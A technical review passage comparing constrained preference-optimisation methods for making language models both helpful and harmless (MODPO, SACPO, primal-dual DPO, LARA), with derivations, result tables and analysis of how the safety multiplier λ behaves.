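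Real datasets usually have only one label per pair, so the margin works less directly. If that label favours A, every training step still raises A relative to B, but the margin reduces the step's weight at the start of training from the usual 0.5 to 0.018. In a similar pair where the annotator preferred B, the weight is 0.98. Across many pairs, this imbalance shifts the model toward safer responses, whereas C-DPO flips the label in the original pair, so that training on it raises B relative to A.

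MODPO weights helpfulness by w and harmlessness by 1 − w. Dividing the objective by w puts it in the form used in this report, with λ = (1 − w)/w and a KL coefficient of β/w, or β(1 + λ). This is the same rescaling as in Safe RLHF. The safety experiments used w = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to λ from 4 down to 0.25, plus the extremes w = 0 and w = 1.

### The model MODPO still needs

MODPO drops the reward model, but the margin requires a cost for each of the two answers. In the safety experiments, this cost came from a model trained beforehand with DPO on the harmlessness labels. β times the log-ratio of that model to the reference model replaces −c. The auxiliary model is as large as the final one, but the same one works for every value of λ, and it is also the finished model for w = 0.

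The developers also tried swapping the roles, with a helpfulness model supplying the margin and harmlessness labels supplying the pairs. In another variant, they replaced the DPO model with an ordinary scorer with a final layer. No version was consistently better.

They also describe a variant that needs no human preferences. It labels each pair by a coin flip and puts the whole combined score, r − λc, into the margin. With equal numbers of labels each way, the loss is lowest when the model favours one answer over the other by the difference in their combined scores. The variant therefore recovers the size of that difference, which C-DPO's hard labels discard, but it again requires both reward and cost scorers. They used it for question answering with three rule-based rewards and did not test it on safety.

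### MODPO against reinforcement learning

MODPO was compared mainly with multi-objective RLHF, which runs PPO on a weighted sum of two learned rewards. Both methods started from the reproduced Alpaca-7B, and the Beaver scorers supplied both the training labels and the evaluation scores. MODPO's range of models was at least as good overall. It tended to do better on helpfulness, while multi-objective RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. MODPO's developers suggest that PPO can easily find harmless responses by exploration, because a refusal is enough.

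The evaluation of MODPO measured KL divergence as well as scores, which Liu and colleagues had not done for C-DPO. At β = 0.1, MODPO did as well as reinforcement learning for the same KL divergence. At β = 0.5, its lead in scores was larger, but its KL divergence was slightly higher. At both settings, it also beat two simpler uses of DPO: averaging the weights of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, and training on both sets of labels at once with a weighted loss.

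With real human labels and GPT judges, MODPO again gave the better trade-off. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but its content policy ruled out rating the helpfulness of answers to dangerous prompts, so an older GPT-3.5 model did that. Training one MODPO model took 4.0 GPU-hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. These figures divide the GPU-hours spent training the margin model among all the models trained with it, so a developer who trains only one saves less.

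### SACPO: two alignments in sequence

SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization) needs no new loss at all. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, showed that ordinary DPO, run twice with the right settings, reaches the same optimum. The reason is that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

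$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)}_{\propto\;\pi_r(y|x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{-c(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\Big)$$

The first two factors are, up to rescaling, the model π_r that DPO on helpfulness labels aims for. The last factor has the form of another alignment step, with π_r as the reference model, −c as the reward and β/λ as the KL coefficient. With y_s for the less harmful answer in a pair and y_h for the more harmful one, the loss for the safety step is

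$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SACPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_s|x)}{\pi_r(y_s|x)}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_h|x)}{\pi_r(y_h|x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose again that the reference model gives A and B equally often, with β = 1 and λ = 0.4. The helpfulness step multiplies the odds of A by e³, to about 20 to 1. The safety step then multiplies them by e⁻⁴, which leaves e⁻¹, or a 27% chance of A. Doing safety first takes the odds to e⁻⁴ and then back up to e⁻¹. Because both steps multiply the odds, their order should not matter, provided that the safety step always uses β/λ and the helpfulness step β. The argument depends on the KL penalty. With most other measures of drift, the best policy is not an exponential reweighting and does not split into two steps this way.

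The two steps can use different prompts and different kinds of data. Wachi and colleagues tried replacing DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. A developer can also start from someone else's helpful model and run only the safety step. But unless the developer knows the β and the reward scale behind that model, the multiplier λ loses its usual meaning, and β/λ only controls how far the safety step can move the model.

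Wachi and colleagues criticise MODPO and C-DPO for needing one dataset whose answers are rated for both reward and safety. The criticism is fair for C-DPO, which scores the same two answers on both measures, but overstated for MODPO. MODPO's loss needs helpfulness labels on its training pairs and a model that can estimate the cost of those answers, and that model can learn from a separate set of prompts.

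### The ratio β/λ in experiments

Wachi and colleagues trained the reproduced Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model with the starting model. They used 129 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval to assess helpfulness and 83 red-teaming prompts from the Safe RLHF project to assess harmlessness. They used separate prompt sets because, in early trials, GPT-4 had rated very cautious models as more helpful on dangerous prompts than the researchers did.

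The table gives win rates against the starting model. The λ column follows from β = 0.1 in the helpfulness step, except for the merged models.

| Model | λ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | adaptive | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
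| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| SACPO, safety first | 10 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| P-SACPO, 25% safety model | – | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| P-SACPO, 50% safety model | – | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| P-SACPO, 75% safety model | – | 76.4% | 76.8% |

The ratio works as a control up to a point. Raising λ from 1 to 4 increased harmlessness by 23 points and reduced helpfulness by fewer than 5. Raising it further to 10 reduced helpfulness by another 6 points without improving harmlessness.

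At λ = 4, SACPO beat Beaver-v1 on both measures. The comparison is reasonably fair, since both came from the same kind of starting model and the same preference data, and the judge, GPT-4, took no part in training. But there were so few prompts that each win rate has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points. The spreads that Wachi and colleagues report, mostly around 1 point, come from having GPT-4 grade the same answers three times, so they do not include variation from the choice of prompts or from repeated training runs. The leads of 9 and 11 points are therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

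SACPO needed less compute. Each step took about an hour on eight 80 GB GPUs, compared with 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs for a round of Safe RLHF. It also improved on the starting model in both helpfulness and harmlessness when Wachi and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and on Pythia-6.9B with PKU-SafeRLHF.

Replacing DPO with KTO in the helpfulness step worked well. With β/λ = 0.025 in the safety step, the resulting model won 72.5% of comparisons on helpfulness and 78.9% on harmlessness. Using KTO in the safety step worked badly, and harmlessness never rose above 53%. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO does not suit safety alignment but do not establish why.

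### Whether the order mattered

Wachi and colleagues conclude that the order generally made little difference, but that there was a gap in some settings. Most of their safety-first runs, however, were not reversals of any helpfulness-first run. They fixed the safety step's KL coefficient at 0.01 and varied the helpfulness step's from 0.01 to 0.1. By the formula above, the target values of λ for these runs are 1, 2.5, 5 and 10, each with a different β.

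Only two runs share a target. Both use β = 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety, so λ = 10. Training on helpfulness first gave win rates of 62.7% and 79.3%, and training on safety first gave 67.2% and 80.7%. The published results label this safety-first run 0.05, apparently a misprint for 0.1, since another run already has that label. The differences of 4.5 and 1.4 points are within sampling error, so this one direct test is consistent with the theory, but it is too small to rule out a modest effect of training order.

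The worst safety-first run used a drift-penalty coefficient of 0.01 in both steps and won 42.8% of helpfulness comparisons. Wachi and colleagues suspect that DPO failed to reach its optimum or that the network could not represent it. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak, since 0.01 is a tenth of the usual coefficient. Cherednichenko and Klypa saw answer quality collapse in DPO at the same value.

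There are still good reasons to expect the order of the stages to have some effect in real training. With one human label per pair, the length of training partly determines how far each stage moves the model. The later stage also trains on answers that the original model wrote, which the model it is now adjusting may rarely produce.

### P-SACPO: merging instead of retraining

SACPO has no procedure for finding λ. Wachi and colleagues avoid C-DPO's repeated updates to λ because each requires a new training run and a noisy evaluation. Their practical variant, P-SACPO, trains a helpfulness model π_r and then realigns it for safety with a deliberately large multiplier λ̄. It averages the weights of the two models, giving the realigned model a share q that can be changed without further training.

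The theory suggests a similar operation. Multiplying powers of the two ideal policies gives

$$\pi_r(y|x)^{1-q}\;\pi_{r-\bar\lambda c}(y|x)^{q}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-q\bar\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

so averaging the models' log-probabilities would produce exactly the policy for λ = qλ̄. P-SACPO averages network weights, which is not the same thing, and the difference shows in the results. The experiment used λ̄ = 10, so q = 0.25 should correspond to λ = 2.5. That merged model's harmlessness was 54.5%, while direct training at λ = 2 gave 69.7%. The mixing ratio therefore does not reveal the multiplier, and a developer has to grade the merged models to choose one.

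With q = 0.75, the merged model scored 2.5 points lower on harmlessness than its safety-realigned parent and 13.7 points higher on helpfulness. It also beat a plain merge of two models trained separately from the reference model. At about the same helpfulness, 76%, the plain merge reached only 61.7% harmlessness. There is no proof that P-SACPO finds the right trade-off, but it was the best of these methods in the experiments.

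SACPO has bounds on lost reward and on violation of the limit. They grow exponentially with 2/β times the estimation error, which includes the error in λ multiplied by the largest possible score. If scores are at most 1 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in λ contributes a factor of e², about 7, and an error of 1 contributes e²⁰, nearly 500 million. The bounds show that an accurate λ matters, but they guarantee almost nothing about a model whose λ was chosen by trying a few values.

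### Primal-dual DPO: solving for the cost

Du and colleagues released primal-dual DPO in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It starts from the same formula as MODPO but isolates the cost:

$$c(x,y)=\frac1\lambda\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)\right)$$

Harmlessness labels follow differences in c. Substituting the formula for both answers cancels the Z term but leaves an unknown difference in reward. Du and colleagues get this from a model π_r trained with DPO on helpfulness labels, whose log-ratio stands in for the reward, as in PeCAN. The loss is then

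$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PD}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\big[d(y_h)-d(y_s)\big]\right)\right],\qquad d(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The reference model cancels in d(y), so d(y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)). Substituting this into the loss and swapping the signs gives exactly the SACPO safety loss. At a fixed λ, primal-dual DPO and SACPO with DPO in both steps are the same training procedure.

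MODPO is equivalent to SACPO with safety alignment first if its harmlessness model is trained by DPO with a KL coefficient of β/λ. In that case, λ times the implied cost is −β times that model's log-ratio to the reference model. The reference model then cancels from the loss, leaving ordinary DPO on helpfulness labels, starting from the harmlessness model. MODPO usually keeps the reference model in the loss so that the same harmlessness model can be used for every λ.

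### The factor 1/λ

To fit a cost difference of Δc, the model must lower the log-odds of the harmful answer by λΔc/β from their value under π_r. For the example pair with β = 1, the shift is 4 at λ = 0.4 but only 0.1 at λ = 0.01. The loss divides the shift by λ to convert it back into a cost, so at λ = 0.01 an error of 0.05 in the log-odds becomes an error of 5 in the cost. The gradient at the start of training is also 40 times as large as at λ = 0.4, although the required shift is much smaller. Optimisers that rescale gradients reduce this problem, but a step of ordinary size can still overshoot.

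The loss is undefined at λ = 0, although the solution there is simply π_r, because harm is not penalised. The published algorithm allows λ to reach zero, but the code keeps it positive by updating log λ. A large λ can make the KL coefficient in the safety step too small. With β = 0.1 and λ = 4, the coefficient is 0.025. A PeCAN model produced garbled text at that value, although the SACPO run scored well.

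### Updating the multiplier, in theory and in code

The full algorithm differs from SACPO in how it searches for λ. It measures the average cost after each training run and adjusts λ, as C-DPO does. To estimate cost without a cost model, Du and colleagues propose asking several people whether each sampled answer is unsafe. If a share p of them say yes, the estimated cost is log(p/(1 − p)).

That estimate is infinite whenever all the annotators agree. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, about one person in 400 would judge an answer with a cost of 6 to be safe, so a panel of normal size would be unanimous. The convergence proof requires many judgements per answer. In practice, Du and colleagues replaced the annotators with a released Beaver cost model, because collecting human feedback during training is expensive.

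Du and colleagues' theorem covers errors in both reward and cost and, unlike the bounds for SACPO, does not assume a known λ. The errors shrink toward zero as the data, the judgements and the number of rounds grow, if the preference data cover the relevant answers. But the theorem concerns a policy that picks one of the trained models at random, so a single model from the set may still exceed the cost limit. The error term grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt–answer pairs, which is enormous for a language model, and the paper leaves large answer spaces to future work. The proof restricts training to policies with bounded rewards and costs, but the code does not.

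Another version gathers new preference pairs during training. It subtracts a bonus from the log-ratio of answers that the data cover poorly, so the model gives them more probability and samples them. The original data therefore do not need good coverage. Du and colleagues give a proof for this version, but their experiments test only the versions with fixed data.

### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA

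The 2025 version compared primal-dual DPO with the reproduced Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v3 and SafeDPO, a 2025 method that swaps the labels when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. Primal-dual DPO was the most helpful, but Beaver-v3 was safer. The 2026 revision added SACPO, P-SACPO and PeCAN, with GPT-4 judging answers to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. With λ fixed at 3, primal-dual DPO did better than SACPO, SafeDPO and PeCAN, about as well as P-SACPO, and worse than Beaver-v3. Du and colleagues also report state-of-the-art performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods.

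The "state of the art" claim on PKU-SafeRLHF holds only without Beaver-v3, which Du and colleagues exclude because of its expense. Beaver-v3 also benefited from fresh data and red-teaming, so its lead cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

Primal-dual DPO and SACPO have identical losses, so primal-dual DPO's lead can't come from a better objective. The released SACPO model has β/λ = 0.025, while primal-dual DPO at λ = 3 has 0.033. SACPO's learning rate is 0.00002 and primal-dual DPO's is 0.00003, and their batch sizes also differ. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the gap.

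The judge is another weak point. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores rose together in this test, which Du and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 giving safer answers higher helpfulness scores when the questions are dangerous. The same problem led Wachi and colleagues to use separate prompts. A ranking from this test shows little about how helpful the models are with ordinary requests.

Du and colleagues ran a more informative test of the auxiliary model, training π_r on smaller and smaller shares of the roughly 27,000 helpfulness pairs and then running the safety step at λ = 3. Cutting the data to 1% lowered the final average reward from 0.14 to −0.69 and the average cost from −10.60 to −12.12. The final model was still safe despite the weak π_r, and the loss of reward was small for a hundredfold cut in data. This suggests that at λ = 3 the safety step largely determines the result.

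For the adaptive version, Du and colleagues took the finished λ = 2 model and ran only 20 more steps, in under an hour on four cards. They report that GPT-4 rated it clearly above P-SACPO, and so presumably above the fixed λ = 3 model as well. The Beaver scorers give a very different picture:

| Primal-dual DPO | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 3 | 0.14 | −10.60 |
| Adaptive, τ = 1.4 | −12.34 | −2.47 |
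| Adaptive, τ = 1.495 | −9.96 | 3.05 |
| Adaptive, τ = 1.5 | −4.26 | 4.54 |
| Adaptive, τ = 1.6 | 1.66 | 5.63 |

Du and colleagues chose τ = 1.495 as a good balance, but by these scores that model is far worse than the fixed-λ model on both measures. Raising the limit by 0.005 also increased the average reward by nearly 6 points, which is too much for so small a change. Training and evaluation used different Beaver cost models, so the average cost can exceed τ without contradiction. The scores still conflict with the GPT-4 ratings, which could be due to a misprint or unstable training. Until someone repeats the experiment, the fixed-λ results are more reliable.

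### Two models or three

Du and colleagues argue that primal-dual DPO saves a lot of memory because it needs two trained models, while Safe RLHF, C-DPO, MoCAN, PeCAN and CAID need three. This count is right for a developer who starts with only labelled pairs. That developer would need a reward model, a cost model and the final model for C-DPO, but only π_r and the final model for primal-dual DPO or SACPO.

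Some methods need fewer training runs when some of the models they use already exist. With the released Beaver scorers, Huang and colleagues trained a MoCAN model in a single DPO run, one fewer than primal-dual DPO takes. If a suitable helpful model is already available, primal-dual DPO and SACPO also need just one run. C-DPO and the full primal-dual algorithm need a run for every λ they try, regardless of how many scorers are already available.

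Safe RLHF has to keep six networks in memory because it scores new answers at every step. C-DPO and MoCAN score a fixed set of answers before training, so they can store the scores and unload the scoring models. Their DPO step then holds only the model in training and the reference model. Primal-dual DPO and SACPO hold the model in training and π_r, so they save no memory compared with C-DPO and MoCAN. Any of these four DPO methods can also store the frozen model's log-probabilities for the fixed pairs, which leaves only one network in memory. The adaptive version of primal-dual DPO needs more memory because it generates answers and scores them with a cost model as it trains, and it ran on four GPUs instead of one.

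The table lists what each method used, except the reference model and the model being trained. CAID comes from *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning*.

| Method | Auxiliary models | Data | Sampling during training | How λ is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, two critics | Helpfulness and harmlessness rankings, safe-or-unsafe labels | At every step | Updated along with the model |
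| MODPO | One margin model, here DPO-trained for harmlessness | Helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs | None | Chosen by hand, one run per value |
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model | Existing pairs, relabelled | After each run, to measure cost | Updated after each run |
| MoCAN | Reward model, cost model | Existing pairs, relabelled, plus scored reference answers | None, only before training | Computed before training |
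| PeCAN | Two DPO models, one for helpfulness and one for safety | Helpfulness pairs and safety pairs, plus reference answers | None in the final run | Computed before the final run |
| CAID | Reward model, cost model | Answers scored by both models | After each run, to measure cost | Updated after each run |
| SACPO | One model aligned for the first goal | Separate helpfulness and harmlessness data, paired or single answers | None | Chosen by hand through β/λ |
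| P-SACPO | Helpfulness model, kept for merging | As for SACPO | None | Set high, then adjusted by the mixing ratio |
| Primal-dual DPO, fixed λ | Helpfulness model | Helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs | None | Chosen by hand, from 1 to 4 |
| Primal-dual DPO, adaptive | Helpfulness model, cost model | As above, plus newly scored answers | At every step | Updated along with the model |
| SafeDPO | None | Helpfulness pairs with safe-or-unsafe labels | None | No λ |

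Every method in the table without a cost model leaves the choice of λ to the developer, does not use λ, or, like PeCAN, measures cost only relative to the reference model. Comparisons alone do not determine where zero lies on the cost scale, so choosing λ for a limit such as τ = 0 still requires a cost model or human annotators to label the trained model's answers as safe or unsafe.

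## How much the choice of multiplier changes the result

C-DPO's multiplier settled at 0.4, Du and colleagues used 3 for the comparison that GPT-4 judged, and LARA, a 2026 method, produced 0.6 for one model and 2.0 for another. These values can't be compared directly, because the multiplier, λ, applies to a cost whose scale depends on the scorer. Even with the same scorers, a given change in λ can have a large effect on a model or almost none, depending on β, the type of label and how often helpfulness and safety conflict in the data.

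### The units of λ

The multiplier λ is an exchange rate between reward and cost, measured in reward per unit of cost. If a cost model's scores all double, and the cost limit doubles too, the right λ halves. In the running example, answer A has a reward of 4 and a cost of 6, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4, so the preferred answer switches from A to B at λ = 3/10. With doubled costs it switches at 3/20, although the answers are the same.

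Doubling both the reward and cost scores leaves the switching point at 0.3. But it doubles the gap between the two combined scores, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. A published λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scorers, the cost limit and β.

Preference data don't determine the scale of a model's scores. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the model widens the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly, so longer training can spread the scores further apart. Two cost models trained on the same labels may therefore need different multipliers.

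A rough correction is to compare the spread of the two scores. Liu and colleagues report that in the C-DPO experiment, the reference model's rewards had a standard deviation of 7.07 and its costs had one of 19.72. At λ = 0.4, the weighted cost therefore had a standard deviation of about 7.9, slightly more than the reward's. That multiplier looks like a light penalty but gave harm and help roughly equal weight, and λ = 1 gave harm nearly three times the weight of help. The spread among answers to the same prompt would be a better measure, since only those differences affect the policy.

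### How fast the ideal policy responds

With the scorers fixed, the average cost of the ideal policy falls at a rate of Var(c)/β as λ rises, where the variance is taken over answers to the same prompt. This is the curvature of the dual function that Huang and colleagues derived. The table shows the effect on the example pair when the reference model gives each answer half the time:

| λ | Average cost, β = 1 | Average cost, β = 0.1 | Chance that a sampled label favours B | Hard label |
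|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.31 | 6.00 | 27% | A |
| 0.28 | 1.50 | 4.81 | 45% | A |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | tie |
| 0.32 | 0.50 | −2.81 | 55% | B |
| 0.35 | −0.22 | −3.93 | 62% | B |
| 0.40 | −1.31 | −4.00 | 73% | B |
| 1.00 | −3.99 | −4.00 | 99.9% | B |

Raising λ from 0.30 to 0.32 lowers the average cost by 0.5 at β = 1 and by 3.8 at β = 0.1. For a pair whose costs differ by Δc, the chance of the riskier answer falls from 90% to 10% as λ rises by about 4.4β/Δc. In this example, that increase is 0.44 at β = 1 and 0.044 at β = 0.1. A developer with a small β and one prompt like this would have to set λ very precisely.

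Across a real dataset, the average cost changes more gradually with λ, because prompts have different switching points. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a pair of answers whose costs differ by 10, with switching points spread evenly between 0 and 1. When β is small, raising λ by 0.1 switches about 100 of the prompts and lowers each one's cost by 10, so the average falls by about 1. The drop is about the same at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.01, because a smaller β makes each prompt switch more abruptly but barely changes how many switch.

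Huang and colleagues' predicted costs are consistent with this. At β = 0.1, they fell by an average of 6.8 per unit of λ between λ = 0.35 and λ = 0.75, whereas the cost for the single example pair falls by 250 per unit at its switching point.

### Hard labels change only at switching points

A hard label changes only when λ crosses the pair's switching point. The example pair gets the same hard label at λ = 0.35 and λ = 1, but a sampled label favours B 62% of the time at λ = 0.35 and almost always at λ = 1.

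With hard labels, two training sets built at different multipliers differ only in the pairs whose switching points lie between the two multipliers. When C-DPO's multiplier rose from 0.4 to 1, the average cost fell by 8.89, and the only labels that changed were for pairs with switching points in that range. Neither β nor rescaling reward and cost by the same factor affects the labels. Raising λ above the highest switching point in the data has no further effect, because the labels already follow the cost model's ranking.

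Hard-label methods are therefore tolerant of small errors in λ. Suppose half of C-DPO's 15,000 pairs can switch labels, with switching points spread evenly between 0 and 1. An error of 0.01 in λ then changes about 75 labels. But hard labels also make λ a coarse control. If many switching points lie close together, a small change in λ relabels many pairs, while a large change elsewhere may relabel none.

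### The share of pairs that can switch

Changing λ can switch the label only on pairs where the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness disagreed on 53.83% of pairs in a 10,000-example dataset, which they call BeaverTails but which comes from the PKU-SafeRLHF release. If the scorers agreed with the annotators, going from λ = 0 to a very large λ would therefore change slightly more than half of the labels. Conflicts were much less common in HelpSteer, a dataset rated for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, at 11.86% with three objectives and 17.94% with five.

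Some of the disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness labels is noise. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed on only about 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. But noise also hides real conflicts, because it pulls the measured conflict rate toward 50%, the rate at which two random labels would disagree. If annotators err independently, those agreement rates imply that a single label is right about 75% of the time for helpfulness and 73% for harmlessness. A measured conflict rate of 54% would then correspond to a true rate of about 66%. This estimate is rough, since the same person may make related mistakes on both questions, but it suggests that noise lowers the measured rate.

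Scorers conflict even more often than the labels do. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured how often a helpfulness scorer and a harmlessness scorer ranked two answers in the same order, using answers from a model optimised for neither goal. On BeaverTails prompts, they agreed on 26.1% of pairs and conflicted on about 74%. This measurement is more relevant to relabelling methods, which use scorers to set the labels, although the answers were newly generated rather than taken from the training pairs.

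Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on equal-sized datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the preference pairs were in conflict. They used MODPO and DPO soups, which averages the weights of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model. More conflict gave worse results on both goals, and at 90% the DPO soups models were barely better than the starting model. But fewer conflicts also narrowed the range of trade-offs that the weights could produce, which Li and colleagues attribute to less varied data.

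Switching points explain the narrower range more simply. Without conflicting pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are identical, so the two models in DPO soups train on the same data and there is no trade-off for the mixing weight to control. Similarly, if C-DPO's conflicting pairs were removed, no multiplier could change the remaining labels.

More recent evidence also favours keeping some conflicting pairs. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing which pairs to label and for which goal, including conflicting pairs when their labels would be informative. With 1,800 labels on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, it gave Qwen3.5-9B an average reward of 10.72 across the two goals, compared with 9.37 for labels chosen at random. The score on the weaker goal rose from 5.43 to 6.74. Vu and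 colleagues also report that excluding all conflicting pairs can make the trained model worse.

### LARA: changing λ without training

Sweeps over λ usually train a new model at each value, so differences between training runs can mask the effect of λ or be mistaken for it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, avoid this with LARA, which leaves the model unchanged. Its main version uses best-of-N selection: the model writes 20 answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc.

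Best-of-N depends only on the order of the combined scores, as hard labels do. Raising λ changes the response to a prompt only when a different answer moves into first place. A LARA sweep therefore shows how the λ values at which this happens are distributed for a model's own answers, without any effects of DPO training.

LARA finds λ from the same dual function as MoCAN. Chittepu and colleagues generated and scored 20 answers to each of 2,000 BeaverTails training prompts, then used binary search to find λ. Binary search works here because the ideal policy's average cost never rises as λ increases. At each step, they tested the midpoint of an interval and kept the upper half if the cost was above the limit, or the lower half otherwise.

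To allow for an unlucky sample of prompts, they resampled the 2,000 prompts 10,000 times, recomputed λ each time and took the 97.5th percentile. This took about two minutes once the answers were scored. Huang and colleagues had found that λ comes out too high with fewer than roughly 100 answers per prompt. This bias matters less here, because the deployed system also chooses from only 20 answers.

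The dual function describes a policy that samples answers with probabilities that depend on β. Best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring answer, so the two match only when β is small enough for that answer to have nearly all the probability. In the example pair with β = 1, the calibrated multiplier is 0.341, but best-of-N at that value always returns B, which gives an average cost of −4 when the limit is 0. These errors only partly cancel over many prompts, so the calibration still has to be checked on the selected answers.

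### The finite-sample bound

Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in λ when the calibration uses N prompts with K answers each. Suppose that rewards lie between −R and R and costs between −C and C, that the search covers values of λ from 0 to Λ, and that the curvature of the dual function is at least μ throughout. If the error is small enough to keep the estimate inside the search interval, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

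$$|\hat\lambda-\lambda^*|\le\frac1\mu\left[2C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2(N+1)/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{C^2\Lambda}{\beta N}+\frac{C}{\sqrt K}\Big(\rho+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\Big)\right],\qquad \rho=e^{2(R+\Lambda C)/\beta}$$

The first two terms come from having a limited number of prompts, and the third from having a limited number of answers to each. Their sum bounds the error in the slope of the dual function, and dividing it by μ gives a bound on the error in λ. The estimate of λ is therefore least certain where the average cost barely changes with λ, which is also where an error in λ has the least effect on cost.

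The third term makes the bound useless at practical sample sizes. Suppose R, C, Λ and β are all 1, which favours the bound given how widely reward and cost scores range in practice. With 2,000 prompts, 20 answers each and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.21, the second is 0.0005 and the third is about 345, although the slope can never exceed 2. Reducing the third term to 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt, and a smaller β would require far more. The theorem shows that the estimate converges, but the resampling is a better guide to its accuracy with 2,000 prompts.

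### The sweep on Llama-3.2-3B

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, after fine-tuning both on the Alpaca instruction data. They trained their own reward and cost models on BeaverTails comparisons. For Llama they also varied the cost limit. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the fall in average cost per unit of λ since the previous row:

| Cost limit τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost | Fall in cost per unit of λ |
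|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.503 | – |
| −3.5 | 0.066 | −3.641 | 2.1 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 | 1.2 |
| −4 | 0.605 | −4.131 | 0.72 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 | 0.23 |
| −4.5 | 17.373 | −4.519 | 0.009 |
| −5 | none found | – | – |

LARA met every achievable limit. No λ could meet the limit of −5, because even choosing the safest of the 20 answers to each prompt leaves the average cost above −5.

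Most of the effect of λ occurs at low values. Raising it from 0 to 0.605 lowered the average cost by 0.63, and raising it further to 17.4 lowered the cost by only another 0.39. For most prompts, the chosen answer had evidently changed to the safest acceptable one well before λ reached 2.

The same figures put bounds on the reward lost, because when best-of-N switches answers at some value of λ, it gives up reward equal to λ times the reduction in cost. Summed over the rows, the first 0.63 of cost reduction lowered the average reward by between 0.08 and 0.22. The last 0.14, between λ = 1.662 and 17.373, lowered it by between 0.24 and 2.5. Setting λ too high therefore adds very little safety and loses more and more reward for each unit of cost reduction.

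In the middle rows, the average cost is 0.13 to 0.14 below the limit, probably because Chittepu and colleagues used the 97.5th percentile. By interpolation between rows, a λ of about 0.42 would meet the limit of −4. They describe 0.6 as the boundary below which the model breaks the limit, but by these figures 0.6 includes a safety margin.

For Qwen, the calibrated λ was 2.0 at a cost limit of 0.8. Llama's limit was −4, so the threefold difference in λ doesn't mean that Qwen needed three times as much caution. Neither limit marks a boundary between safe and unsafe, because the cost models were trained only on comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues chose a stricter limit for Llama because its starting model already had a low average cost. They repeated the basic test on Llama-3.1-8B, and the calibrated λ again met the limit, so the calibration isn't limited to 3B models.

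### LARA against Safe RLHF and SafeDPO

For a separate evaluation, Chittepu and colleagues used the Beaver project's "unified" reward and cost models, which they had not used to select the answers. On 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, they compared Llama at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0 with models trained by Safe RLHF and SafeDPO.

By these scores, best-of-N gave very harmful answers at λ = 0. At λ = 2.0 it was less helpful than at 0.6 and only marginally safer. At the calibrated value, it had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of any method that left the model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as safe, but Safe RLHF did better than both.

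The comparison also covered three methods that use r − λc to guide the choice of each token. ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished answers, PARGS trains one on partial answers, and CD-Q trains a network to predict the finished answer's score. All three were safer but less helpful than the starting model. The calibrated λ is only a rule of thumb in these methods, because the theory concerns complete answers.

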